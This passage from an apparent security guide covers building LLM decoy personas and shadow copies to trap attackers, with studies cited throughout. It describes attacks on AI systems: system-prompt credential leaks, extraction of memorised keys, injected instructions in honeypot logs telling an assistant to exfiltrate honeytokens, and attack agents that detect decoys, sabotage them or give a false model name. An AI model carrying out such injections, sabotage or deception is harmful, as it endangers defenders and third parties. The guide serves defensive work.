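A builder could use both by putting the context bomb in a file, such as an old backup, that the attacker reaches only after the persona has recorded enough. But the detector may divert an employee by mistake, and if that employee is working through an AI assistant, the bomb would stop the assistant just as effectively.

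## Keeping real data and systems out of the decoy's reach

The longer an attacker interacts with a decoy, the more chances they have to find something real in it. A genuine password could come from the persona's instructions, the earlier conversation, the model's training data or a server the decoy shares with the production agent. Telling a model to keep a secret does not reliably stop it from revealing one, so the builder has to make sure the decoy holds no real secrets and cannot reach any. Invented material carries a separate risk, because a made-up server name may match a real server that belongs to someone else.

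### Instructions and conversation history

lopes.id's *Burn After Writing* is an account of building a fake internal AI assistant. The builder put real-looking credentials into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, with strict rules about when to reveal them. The model revealed them anyway, once after the builder had typed only "good morning". After some rephrasing, a model with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion gave them up about equally easily. The leak did damage even though the credentials were bait, since anyone who receives a password for saying hello can credibly deny having asked for it.

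Real secrets usually get into a decoy persona's instructions by accident. A builder who copies the production agent's system prompt to get the tone right may also copy server names, colleagues' names and internal procedures. The persona's instructions should contain only invented facts and information the company already publishes. An attacker who extracts all of the instructions may then learn that the assistant is a decoy, but will learn nothing about the real systems.

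The conversation history passed to the decoy is harder to control because users write part of it. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of users' conversations with language models about code, found 34 different real API keys in 84 conversations, some of them still in use. Passing on only the messages the sender has seen does not remove such keys, because an employee may have pasted one before an intruder took over the account. The intruder can already read the key by scrolling up, but passing it to the decoy also copies it to the decoy's model provider, logs and dashboard.

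Code can mask keys before a session is handed to the decoy. The same researchers trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders, mainly by how many digits a string contains and how random it looks. In a test, it missed 26 of 7,500 real-looking keys. A scanner like this will not detect a customer's name or a password made of ordinary words. If the production agent has already displayed real customer records in a session, closing the session is safer than diverting it to the decoy.

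The ledger can carry real facts between users' sessions if the builder copies the production agent's earlier claims into it and also gives every account the same basic story. A real file name from one user's session could then appear in a file listing shown to an attacker in another session. Code should mark every fact that came from the production agent and keep it out of the shared story.

### Secrets the model memorised

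A model whose instructions contain no real keys may still write somebody else's, because public code contains many keys and models memorise some of them. In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected public files that contained six kinds of commercial keys and identifiers. They cut each file off just after the key's fixed opening characters, such as "AIza" for a Google key, and had code models continue the text. The models produced 1,076 real secrets with the researchers' method, which steers a model towards memorised strings, and 845 with a standard search for the most likely text.

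Nie and colleagues checked whether a string was real by trying it on the service. If that failed, they searched for it on GitHub and discarded obvious samples, such as strings containing "EXAMPLE". Their total therefore includes keys that no longer work. One of the six kinds is a Stripe test key, which cannot move real money. They also cite earlier work in which GitHub's Copilot generated 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer generated 129.

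An attacker who asks a decoy for config.yaml is asking the model to complete a settings file, which is much like the experiments that test whether code models reproduce their training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that models memorise data-carrying content at a higher rate than ordinary code or documentation, and that larger models memorise more. From one model, the researchers recovered 47% of the training samples they had identified as potentially extractable. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) gives an example of the code model StarCoder writing a username, email address and birthday as well as a password when asked to set up a user configuration. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) lists directory structures among the private details that code can contain, so a file listing that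 the decoy seems to have invented could describe a real company's server.

Those models are old, but the problem persists. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, recovered credentials from three deployed commercial systems using only their text output. All these researchers were trying to extract secrets, so their results do not show how often a decoy would repeat one by chance.

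Most of this risk is removed if code writes every secret and scans the rest of the reply. When a scan finds an unexpected key, the code should replace it without testing whether it works, because a successful test would log in to a stranger's account.

A builder who runs an open model can also check the probability the model gives each token of a secret it writes. Nie and colleagues found that when a model reproduces a real secret, its first tokens are uncertain, but by the tenth it typically gives each token a probability above 0.9. The probabilities usually stay much lower when it invents a secret. If the model writes a supposedly random string with near certainty, it has probably memorised it.

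### Tools, keys and network connections

Attackers also try to break into the machine that runs a decoy. Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes requests that told the company's model honeypot to download and run an installer containing a backdoor and a cryptocurrency miner. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports a campaign that tried to make model servers connect to addresses the attackers controlled, partly by abusing the function that downloads new models. If a decoy on a company's internal network carried out either kind of request, it would give the attacker a way in.

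Tech Jack Solutions (2026) advises checking that the honeypot's machine has no network path to production and that its language model key is used only by the decoy. If the key is shared, an attacker who sends many messages could use up the production agent's quota. A separate account with a spending limit prevents this and caps the bill.

The firewall should block all outgoing connections from the decoy except those to the model provider. Before each set of runs in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, the researchers confirmed that the attack agent could reach its model provider only through a proxy, that it could reach the intended target but not outside hosts, and that the system logged every blocked attempt. They were confining an attacker, but the same four checks work on a decoy's machine.

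The persona should never call a production tool, even a read-only one, because a search tool that looks harmless may return a real contract. If the persona offers database queries, code should run them against the fake database.

A diverted request may carry a real credential. A web request from a signed-in user normally includes a session cookie or token that also works on the company's other services. If the router forwards the request unchanged, anyone who breaks into the decoy can collect the credentials of every diverted user, including honest employees. The router should remove the credential and send the decoy a random session label instead.

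### Moving attackers to a shadow copy

Even a perfectly isolated decoy does not protect the production agent from requests that arrive before the switch. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, from Soongsil University, measured this risk on web applications.

1. Before any attack, a language model called the analyst reads an export of the application's code and configuration, from which the researchers have removed the secrets. It also tests a staging copy, then lists up to ten places where an attack is likely.
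2. Another model, the designer, sees only that list and a description of the application. It plans decoy pages, fake addresses, hints that lead to them, honeytokens and detection rules.
3. The designer writes every fake value as a placeholder, and code fills in new values for each run. An attacker therefore cannot recognise the bait from an earlier run's values.
4. Six automatic checks test the plan. One of them, for example, confirms that up to 20 existing addresses still behave as before.
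5. During an attack, a router labels each client normal, suspect or confirmed. A request that looks like an attack makes the client suspect, as do five "not found" errors within 20 requests. Using a honeytoken, opening a decoy or attacking a place near the top of the analyst's list makes it confirmed.
6. Every new request from a confirmed client goes to the shadow copy, and the client never returns to the real application.

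Because the designer never reads the code, it cannot copy private details from it directly. A persona builder can use the same separation. One model summarises the real system, a person checks the summary, and a second model invents the story from it.

The researchers compared this static plan with no defence and with an extended version that adds new bait during the attack, confirms suspected attackers sooner and uses a "secret guard". If the real application's response would contain the real secret, the guard confirms the client as an attacker and sends the shadow copy's answer instead.

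| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, static plan | Real target compromised, extended version | Exploit worked only on the shadow copy, static plan | Exploit worked only on the shadow copy, extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
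| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The ARTEX results are stronger evidence than the Opus results, because the researchers developed the defence on the CVE-Bench tasks using notes on how Opus behaved. Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench runs against the static plan were valid. ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the others, and the application failed to start properly in the remaining two. None of the 31 valid runs ended in a compromise, but the true compromise rate could still be as high as 11.2%. The extended version's improvement against Opus, from five compromises to one, could easily be due to chance.

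The defence mostly diverted attacks to the shadow copy without stopping them. ARTEX often took control of that copy, so a builder has to treat it as a hostile machine and fill it with invented data, never a snapshot of the real database.

ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 tasks. In 20 of them it had no working exploit, so the bait alone would have given its operator a false result. The planted value appeared in 25 other runs, but ARTEX questioned it in seven of them, and in the other 18 it was only in raw output that ARTEX never reported.

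### The gap before diversion

With the static plan, the router typically confirmed ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and after five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, seven and four attack requests reached the real application before confirmation, but none led to a compromise. Against Opus, however, in one of the five compromises the attacker received a real secret before confirmation.

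ARTEX's wide probing helped the router. The analyst had named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans, but ARTEX usually touched some other bait or predicted target first. An attacker who already knew the vulnerable part could go straight to it and might succeed with the first request.

In one run, the router took 133 seconds to confirm ARTEX as an attacker. ARTEX had sent more than 31,000 requests to an upload address that did not exist, but the router classified it only as a suspect until it opened a decoy page. Ten requests already in transit at that point still reached the real application, where they did no harm.

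A chat agent can have a problem similar to those ten requests. If the production agent has started a database query when the detector flags the session, the result may arrive after the switch. The switch should cancel running tool calls, discard their results and stop any reply still appearing on the sender's screen. It is also worth copying the secret guard, with code that compares every reply from the production agent with a scrambled list of the company's real keys, whether or not the session looks suspicious.

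Many model gateways send a request to a second model when the first one times out. If the second model is the production agent, an attacker can escape the decoy by overloading it. When the decoy fails, the gateway should return the production agent's usual error message and keep the session on the decoy.

The researchers' setup exposed names that could reveal the decoy. The shadow copy's container names began with "ad-s-", while the real application's began with "ad-p-". In its reports, ARTEX never concluded from these names that it was on a copy. The static plan's decoy links also carried a marker called "__artex_token", which ARTEX saw in 40 of 58 runs. Neutral names would fix both problems. The real secret appeared in none of the 117 recorded transcripts of ARTEX runs with a decoy.

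Besides the cost of planning, each protected application needs a second copy, and the router uses about 50 MB of memory. The model that adds bait during an attack cost a further $1.76 to $1.92 in a typical run, without a clear benefit.

The study has important limits. The researchers kept one run per task and setup, so they could not measure how much the results vary. Each attacker had a private entrance to the application, so the router never had to work out which requests came from the same client, as it would in a real service. The router never confirmed the only harmless visitor as an attacker, but that visitor was a program that followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything. The researchers also did not test a router that blocks the same clients, so the results don't show that a shadow copy protects better than an error page.

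### Logs

A decoy's logs include messages from honest users whom the detector diverted by mistake, and these messages may contain customer data or passwords. The operator should mask keys before storing a message, give few people access to the logs, and delete a session's record once a reviewer has found it harmless and corrected any false information the decoy gave the user. The logs also list every honeytoken the decoy has issued, so an intruder who reads them would know which keys to avoid.

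An analyst's own AI tools are another risk. *Finding Signal in the Noise* (Bodolay, 2026) describes running a honeypot with AI assistance. When a model reads the logs, text that an attacker typed to the decoy becomes an indirect injection against the defender. For example, the attacker might tell any assistant reading the record to mark the session harmless and send the list of honeytokens to an outside address. There seems to be no published case of this in a honeypot's logs, but *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites research in which agents followed instructions planted in tool output, and a log file is much the same kind of input.

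The model that reads the logs should therefore have no tools and no internet access. It can fill in fixed fields, such as the type of attack and the item requested, which ordinary code then checks and displays. A person should decide whether to close a case. HoneyTrap's Forensic Tracker needs the same limits, because it reads the attacker's messages and passes its findings to other agents.

Analysts who read the logs need some protection too. Mantis used control codes to hide text on a human's screen, and an attacker can hide text from an analyst the same way. The log viewer should print such codes as visible characters. A web dashboard also has to display the attacker's text without running any code it contains.

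### Invented values that belong to someone

When a persona names a server, an attack agent may start attacking it within seconds. If the model made up the address, the victim could be an unrelated hospital or small business. About six in seven random IPv4 addresses are public, and organisations already hold nearly all of those. Plausible domain names are often taken too.

Standards bodies reserve some values for documentation, including the domain example.com and the addresses 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Nobody can own these, so using them in a decoy harms no one, but they appear in so many manuals that any capable attacker will recognise them.

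| Type of value | Risk to outsiders | What an attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public domain or address made up by the model | High | Nothing unusual until they connect |
| Value reserved for documentation | None | An obvious sample |
| Private network address, such as one beginning with 10 | None | A normal internal server that they cannot reach from outside |
| Domain or address that the defender owns | None | A normal server, which can also record the visit |

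Private addresses suit most servers in a persona's story. They are safe to show outsiders because the public internet does not carry traffic to them, but an invented address may match that of a real machine on the company's own network. An intruder who already has access to that network could then use the address to find the machine. Code should compare every invented address and host name with the company's internal records before the persona goes live.

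If the decoy's story needs a public address, the defender should register a separate domain for it, because browsers may send real login cookies to a subdomain of the company's main site. The defender also has to keep renewing the domain for as long as anyone might have a transcript that mentions it. If the registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and receive any traffic the bait still attracts.

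Decoy records can also name real people and businesses. The models that Landsborough and colleagues tested filled a music database with many real musicians. If the freight company's fake database shows that a real firm has 12 overdue invoices, the decoy has spread a false claim about that firm. A builder can generate the 412 customer names in advance, check them against a public company register and delete the matches. For staff, account names such as dmarsh reveal less than a full name, birthday and phone number. Staff email addresses should use the domain the defender owns. Bank details are best left out, since a random account number may be valid.

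### When strangers use the decoy as a free model

Some visitors want the decoy's language model more than its invented files. Renato, a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, discovered this with a honeypot that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The original report is the SANS diary *The Coding-Agent Trap: When a "Free" LLM Endpoint Is the Adversary* (31 August 2026).

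Ullrich (2026), in *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*, says that the honeypot advertised a few unremarkable models, but visitors began asking for models it did not offer. He concludes that someone had apparently found the address and advertised it to clients as a better model, perhaps the latest Opus. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026), a vendor's account of the diary, adds that the address ended up in directories of "free" models for developers.

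OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that a stranger's coding agent sent the honeypot a genuine working session, including the session history, file system output, the folders in use and a list of the tools available on the stranger's computer. The honeypot did not trigger any of those tools, but a malicious operator could have used them to run commands on that computer.

There is an organised market for this kind of access. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) noticed in January 2026 that many requests to SANS honeypots contained only that question. He read this as a search for open models to use. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) reports 27,000 such queries and quotes a GreyNoise researcher who considers the resulting list of open models valuable to brokers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands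 of attacks* describes an operation in which scanners found open models, other machines tested them, and a marketplace resold access at a 40% to 60% discount.

Some buyers and thieves use the models to attack other people. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that between March and May 2026, three operators ran offensive tools, including two automated programs for breaking into systems, on the company's honeypots. Sysdig captured another attack program running on a model server it was watching. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a group that moved a workflow with five AI sub-agents to exposed servers after using up its paid credits. A careless defender could therefore supply the model that plans an attack on a third party, and pay to run it.

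A persona behind a company login is less useful to resellers than an open model server, but its model can still write attack code if an attacker talks it out of its role. The persona should keep to its subject, give short answers, limit each account's use and run on a model that retains its safety training. The decoy should accept traffic only from the switch and reject any request that includes its own system instructions or tool list, because those are signs that somebody is using it as a general-purpose model.

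Some decoys invite this traffic on purpose. TokenTrap, a decoy-persona package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, offers a chat address and imitates OpenAI's programming interface to bait agents looking for exposed models. It uses the message history that the caller sends with each request to work out how far a conversation has progressed. If a reseller listed such an address, a stranger's coding agent would send the decoy its entire transcript. The decoy might then answer with invented passwords or file paths, which the agent could write into the stranger's program. TokenTrap can limit the number of requests, but this would not protect a stranger whose session gets through. An operator should return a plain error to any request that looks like a coding session and delete the request's contents.

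### A checklist before launch

To test many leak paths at once, the builder puts a different honeytoken in each real place the decoy should not be able to reach, such as the production agent's instructions, the customer database and the file server. A test team then attacks the decoy for several days. If a honeytoken appears in a reply, a log or the ledger, the builder can tell which place it leaked from.

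| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The persona's instructions contain only invented or public facts | Search them for real server names, staff and keys |
| The handover contains only messages the sender saw, with keys masked | Divert a session containing a test key, then search the decoy's prompts, ledger and logs for it |
| Code writes every secret | Request 100 configuration files and match every key in the replies to a ledger entry |
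| The router removes login tokens | Inspect a diverted request on the decoy's machine |
| The decoy can connect only to its model provider | Try to reach a production server and an outside address, and confirm that the firewall blocks and logs both attempts |
| The decoy has its own model account and spending limit | Use up the limit and confirm that the production agent still works |
| Tool calls stop at the switch | Start a slow query, trigger a diversion and confirm that no result arrives |
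| A failed decoy never falls back to the production agent | Shut down the decoy's model and send a message |
| Every address, domain and customer name is private, unused or owned by the defender | Look each one up in public registers and internal records |
| The decoy accepts only diverted chat sessions | Send one request directly and another with its own tool list, and confirm that the decoy rejects both |
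| Text in the logs cannot control the defender's tools | Put a harmless command in a test message and confirm that nothing carries it out |

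## Testing whether an attacker can tell

A decoy can pass every leak check and still be obvious to the person talking to it. Attackers who recognise it stop revealing their methods and may look for a way back to the production agent. The builder should therefore find the decoy's giveaways first and measure how often a suspicious tester spots it.

### Signs that give a decoy away

*SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, groups the signs that have exposed network honeypots. Some honeypots contain default files or services that do not fit the machine they imitate, some reply too slowly or in the wrong format, and some report actions that never happened, such as a download that produces no network traffic. The table applies the same ideas to a chat persona.

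| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or speed changes at diversion | A different model takes over | Compare length, formatting and delay in the replies just before and after the switch |
| Answers differ when repeated | The model invents a fact again instead of using the ledger | Ask again in other words, later in the session and from a second account |
| Unusual compliance | The persona agrees to whatever the sender asks | Request a file that does not exist |
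| Bait in every reply | The instructions push the model to offer secrets | Count the fake credentials in answers to harmless questions |
| Values fail outside checks | The model made up a key, an address or an action | Run format checks, and look for the email the persona says it sent |
| The persona reveals its instructions | The model repeats its own prompt | Ask for the instructions directly, in translation and as a summary |

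A program can recognise a model by its writing style. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues cite a classifier that told five vendors' models apart with 97% accuracy, using only the text of their replies. Few human attackers would train such a classifier, but an attack program could include one. A decoy model from the same family as the production model should be harder to tell apart from it this way.

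Speed is harder to match. In Jin's cost test, the production model took 20.9 seconds per request and his trained decoy took 9.1. He attributes the gap to the decoy's shorter requests, so a fair comparison would time both models on the same requests. In *Honeyval*, a test framework for simulated web services, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) found that reducing the delay made attackers more likely to detect the decoy.

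Attackers have checked for missing effects since at least 2004. *SoK* describes Honeypot Hunter, a program spammers used to test the relay servers that hid their addresses. The program asked a server to connect back to the spammer's machine. If the server reported success but no connection arrived, it was a honeypot. A persona that offers to email a report would fail in the same way, because its firewall blocks outgoing connections. The finance assistant in the earlier examples avoids the problem because it has read-only access.

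### HoneyRoute's fidelity experiment

Jin's experiment is the closest published test of whether a substitute assistant sounds like the real one. He sent 300 harmless requests to the production model and to each decoy. He then used the language model GLM-5.3 to judge whether each decoy's reply meant the same thing as the production model's, requiring a yes or no before its reasons.

Jin tested the trained decoy, or replica, and a version that added a fake credential to every one of the replica's replies. A selective version added a credential only when a request looked suspicious, and worded it as a natural aside.

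| Decoy | Pairs judged equivalent | Agreement | Agreement with the order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained replica | 264 of 284 | 92.9% | About 93% |
| Fake credential in every reply | 19 of 249 | 7.6% | About 80% |
| Fake credential added selectively | 224 of 252 | 88.9% | About 85% |

Jin left out the pairs that the judge could not decide. If all those pairs differed, the replica's agreement would fall to 88% and the selective version's to 75%.

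The last column comes from a second pass with the same judge. In the original test, the judge used the production reply as the reference and treated the added credential as a serious difference. When Jin made the decoy's reply the reference, the judge mostly ignored the credential, and 72% of its verdicts changed from no to yes. Jin keeps 7.6% as the cautious estimate, but the result moves from 8% to 80% when the two replies are swapped, so it is not a useful measurement of what an attacker would notice.

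The replica's overall score hardly changed between the two passes. The judge gave the same verdict on 89.6% of its pairs both times, but about 87% would match by chance if each pass had independently returned "yes" for a random 93% of pairs. The judge therefore gave a stable average but did not reliably identify which replies differed.

Jin also gave 89 of the pairs to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from another company. On the replica's pairs, the two judges agreed 74% of the time. After adjusting for how he chose the pairs, Jin estimated the replica's agreement at 93% with this judge too. On the version with a credential in every reply, both judges accepted 42% of the selected pairs. The second judge used the same prompt as the first, so it doesn't resolve the problem with the order.

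The selective version still added bait to 116 of the 300 harmless requests, or 38.7%. It did so when a request scored at least 0.7 on the router or resembled a probe that asks the model to repeat a random string. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the share of harmless requests whose score triggered bait from 22.3% to 6.7%, but also cut the share of attack requests that triggered bait from 88% to 65%. On another day's traffic, 11 of 43 harmless requests triggered bait.

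The 88.9% figure therefore covers replies both with and without a credential. If the replies without one matched production as often as the replica's did, the replies with a credential matched about 83% of the time. That is still far better than 7.6%, which suggests the wording of the bait matters as well as its frequency.

### Why harmless requests are not enough

Jin's test did not cover the kind of request an attacker would make, such as one for config.yaml. The production agent should refuse that request, and a perfect copy of it would refuse too. A decoy persona has to answer it, and this is when the attacker is paying the most attention.

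The judge also compared only the meaning of single replies, so it could not detect delays, changes of style in mid-conversation or contradictions with much earlier messages. Its task was not to find the fake, and a reader trying to do that would look for different things.

In another respect, the test may be too strict. A chat model can answer the same question differently each time, and Jin does not report how often two replies from the production model matched. If that figure were 94%, the replica's 92.9% would be almost as high as could be expected. An attacker also rarely has a production reply to the same question for comparison. A builder who repeats the experiment should include pairs of production replies as a baseline.

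### Fidelity against traceability

Fidelity is how closely the decoy's replies match what the production agent would have said. Traceability is how much the decoy's replies and records help identify or track the attacker. The two conflict because the attacker can notice a fake credential that the defender can track. Jin scores both from 0 to 1.

| Decoy | Fidelity | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained replica | 0.93 | 1.0 |
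| Fake credential in every reply | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| Fake credential added selectively | 0.89 | 0.83 to 1.0 |

He describes the limit on traceability with a formula from information theory:

T ≤ I(A; S)

T is traceability, A is the attacker's identity and S is the signal hidden in the reply. I(A; S) measures, in bits, how much knowing the signal reduces uncertainty about the attacker. If a decoy gives the same password to 1,000 senders, later use of that password doesn't show which of them it came from, so the signal carries zero bits. A different password for each sender carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000), enough to identify one conversation.

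The replica only partly avoids the conflict. It records the whole session without changing its replies, but the log doesn't cover what the attacker does elsewhere. A honeytoken can raise an alert weeks later, when it is used from another machine.

A traceability score of 1.0 also means only that the decoy collected a signal in every session, not that the signal identified anyone. To test whether signals could identify attackers, Jin disguised requests from 30 attack campaigns as the work of new senders. His program was right 10.2% of the time when it linked two requests to the same campaign, and it found 28.9% of the true links. He points out that many of the campaigns were nearly identical. A better version, given one request and asked to choose its campaign, was right 56.7% of the time with 30 candidates and 25% with 150.

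For a persona that invents files, the conflict between tracking the attacker and keeping the reply believable is milder than one would expect from Jin's numbers. A settings file needs a password anyway, so using a unique honeytoken as that password makes the attacker trackable without adding anything odd to the reply.

### How well attack agents recognise decoys

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro and colleagues ran their attack agent on three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The models recognised 979 of 1,008 honeypots (the 97% mentioned earlier) when the prompt pointed out known clues in the results and explained them, and 189 (the 19%) when it did not.

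The probes found at least one clue in nearly every case in both groups. The models without help usually had the evidence but did not recognise what it meant.

The 19% is an average over very different honeypots, most of them industrial control systems, which the models knew little about. The results for Cowrie, a simulated shell, are more relevant to a chat persona, and the researchers also tested a real server of the same type.

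| Attack program | Simulated shell called a honeypot | Real server called a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii without clues | 98 of 144 (68%) | 7 of 144 (5%) |
| Rouxii with clues | 141 of 144 (98%) | 1 of 144 (1%) |
| PentestGPT | 8 of 144 (6%) | 19 of 144 (13%) |
| HackingBuddy | 31 of 198 (16%) | 35 of 198 (18%) |

On a familiar type of system, Rouxii's models recognised most of the decoys without help. The other two programs ran on the same models but labelled the real server a honeypot slightly more often than the fake one, so their labels were no use for telling the two apart. Testing HackingBuddy only on decoys would have suggested that it recognised 16% of them.

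The models gave sensible reasons for some of their correct answers, such as a login that accepted an obviously made-up username or a service that sent the same answer to every probe. Other reasons were doubtful. One model flagged a web page as suspicious because it treated the page's date, 16 July 2026, as being in the future. The honeypot software dated from May and June 2026 and the paper from September, so the page's date was probably correct and the model's assumed current date too early.

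No comparable list of clues seems to exist for chat personas, but an attacker could easily write one like the table of signs above.

Vero and colleagues tested web services simulated by language models against attacking agents that included Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The agents could report a honeypot and leave, but they had no list of clues to look for. In most cases they recognised well under 40% of the decoys, and they sent an average of 78.5 requests per session, compared with 30.7 for simple scripted decoys. These results are encouraging for decoys whose replies come from a model, but the decoy and the attacker both had the service's full specification, and the attacker had not used a real version of the service first, as a diverted attacker may have.

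### Identifying the model behind an attack

The defender can also try to identify the attacker's model from what it writes. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that require a visitor to name its model and write a short text, such as a change record, before releasing credentials. A program accepts the first plausible model name. If there is none, it compares short sequences of letters in the text with those in samples from known models.

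On two of these services, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. Using the writing alone, it did so in about half. In a smaller test, the researchers instructed agents to give a false name, and they did so in 92% of runs. The model could still be identified from its writing in 77% of runs, compared with 81% without the instruction. This test used six models, which partly explains why writing alone worked more often than it did with 15.

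A chat persona already receives free text, and it could get more by asking which ticket a request belongs to, as a real internal assistant might. Nobody appears to have tested this with a persona. The result would also be meaningless if the attacker wrote the messages personally.

How the defender asks for the model's name makes a large difference. When Pasquini and colleagues made it a required field in the connection, they got the true name in 14 of 15 runs. When they used a hidden prompt injection, they got it in none of 30. Every agent recognised the injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs examined for suspicion, the agent went on to call the machine a trap. A persona that depends on the attacker believing it should therefore not contain injected instructions. The researchers excluded another 20 runs from the suspicion analysis because the agents had looked up the machine's network name,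 which contained the word "trap".

### A test procedure

A fair comparison for testing a persona is hard to find. The production agent refuses to hand over passwords, so a tester who gets one knows that the persona answered. Vero and colleagues faced a similar problem and gave their attackers real applications with deliberate weaknesses. A persona builder can likewise compare the persona with a copy of the production agent that has weakened safeguards and access only to invented data.

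1. **Blind sessions.** At the start of each session, a program chooses the decoy or the weakened copy at random. The tester first chats with the normal production agent, so that each session includes a switch. After a fixed number of messages, the tester answers "real" or "decoy" and gives a reason.
2. **Harmless requests.** A judge compares decoy and production replies as in Jin's experiment, in both orders and with pairs of production replies as a baseline.
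3. **Repeated questions.** A script asks 300 questions about facts in the ledger, then asks them again in other words, half of them from a second account. Code compares the answers.
4. **Offline checks.** Programs test every key, file size, date and table the decoy has produced, including the checksums and account numbers described earlier.
5. **Requests for the instructions.** Code searches the replies for any eight consecutive words from the persona's real instructions, and a person reads them for paraphrases.
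6. **Informed testers.** Half of the human testers and attack agents learn that decoys exist and receive the table of signs. The builder reports their results separately.
7. **Interviews.** Pasquini and colleagues kept each agent's context after an attack and asked it, as its operator would, whether the target was a honeypot.

An interview can create the suspicion it is supposed to measure. No agent objected to the required name field during an attack, but two of nine called it suspicious when the researchers interviewed them. The builder should count only suspicions that the agent raised unprompted, and use the interviews to find faults in the design. Pasquini and colleagues also had a model criticise each design before the attack tests, which is an easy way to catch obvious faults.

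The persona passes steps 3 to 5 only with zero failures, because one contradiction or leaked instruction can expose it. Even 300 questions without a contradiction are compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to 1.3%. The builder should repeat the whole procedure whenever either model changes, since an update to the production agent can make its voice differ from the persona's.

### What 20 sessions can show

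A tester who guesses will be right about half the time. If testers judge 20 blind sessions and get 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 30% to 70%, so they may still be able to spot the decoy more often than chance.

If testers get 15 right, the interval for their accuracy is 53% to 89%. Guessing produces 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time, so the decoy has clearly failed. But testers with a true accuracy of 70% would reach 15 only 42% of the time, so a builder who treats anything below 15 as a pass would approve this easily recognised decoy more often than not.

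A better rule is to set the highest acceptable accuracy in advance and require the whole confidence interval to lie below it. The table uses 60%, which is not an established standard.

| Blind sessions | Most correct answers allowed | Chance that a truly undetectable decoy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 13% |
| 100 | 50 | 54% |
| 200 | 106 | 82% |
| 400 | 220 | 98% |

Twenty sessions can be enough to identify a bad decoy but are too few to confirm that a decoy is good, because it would pass only if testers did worse than guessing.

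The figures assume independent sessions, and a tester who has noticed one giveaway will look for it in every later session. If 20 testers judge ten sessions each and the correlation between one tester's results is 0.2, the 200 sessions are worth only about 71 independent ones:

200 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 71

Two hundred human sessions of 15 minutes each would take 50 hours. A practical compromise is to use about 20 human sessions to find faults and several hundred sessions with attack agents to estimate how often the decoy is detected. That estimate applies to those agents and is only weak evidence about people.

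### After the attacker finds out

An attacker who recognises the decoy may leave, and the defender then learns nothing more. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack agent designed to recognise and avoid decoys. It rejects machines that look fake, ranks the rest by how genuine they seem and how serious their weaknesses are, and checks again after breaking in. If a machine's replies are inconsistent or templated, the agent abandons it and uses its budget elsewhere. In a chat attack, an attacker following the same policy would go back to looking for the production agent.

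An attacker may also stay and mislead the defender. Cordeiro and colleagues gave their agents ways to sabotage the honeypots they recognised. One method overwrote the station name that a fake fuel-tank monitor displayed to later visitors, and another froze a honeypot without leaving an entry in its log. Agents with the list of clues went ahead with sabotage in 655 of 663 cases. The researchers had supplied the methods and described the work as an authorised test, so this is evidence that agents will use sabotage methods they are given. It doesn't show whether they would invent their own.

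An attacker can plant false evidence through chat alone by imitating another group's wording, pretending to want the wrong database or sending the decoy attacks that look harmless. Jin retrains his router on diverted conversations, so a patient attacker might train it to miss some attacks. His checks before each release would catch a general fall in recall, but not a failure on attacks missing from his test set. The operator should mark where a sender first seems to suspect the decoy and exclude everything after that point from the training data.

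Deception can still work on people who know about it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional security testers attacked a network. Those who were told it might contain decoys made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't identify the decoys. According to *SoK*, the possibility of a honeypot also gives attackers a reason to try known, low-effort methods before risking a valuable new one.

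Some evidence suggests that deterrence works on AI agents too. Cordeiro and colleagues asked their agents for a next step, then asked again after warning them that honeypots were present. The warning led agents with the list of clues to replace 40% of their planned attacks with avoidance, compared with 23% for agents without the list. These figures cover planned attacks on both real and fake services. However, the agents were only answering a questionnaire and did not have to act on their answers.

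In *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, Pappa and Williams recommend planning for attackers to discover decoys. The defender leaves a few obvious fake files for the attacker to notice and avoid, so that the attacker feels confident of having found the deception and examines the next, better-hidden decoy less carefully. Pappa and Williams acknowledge that discovery can either deter attackers or make them bolder, and their evidence for the method is anecdotal.

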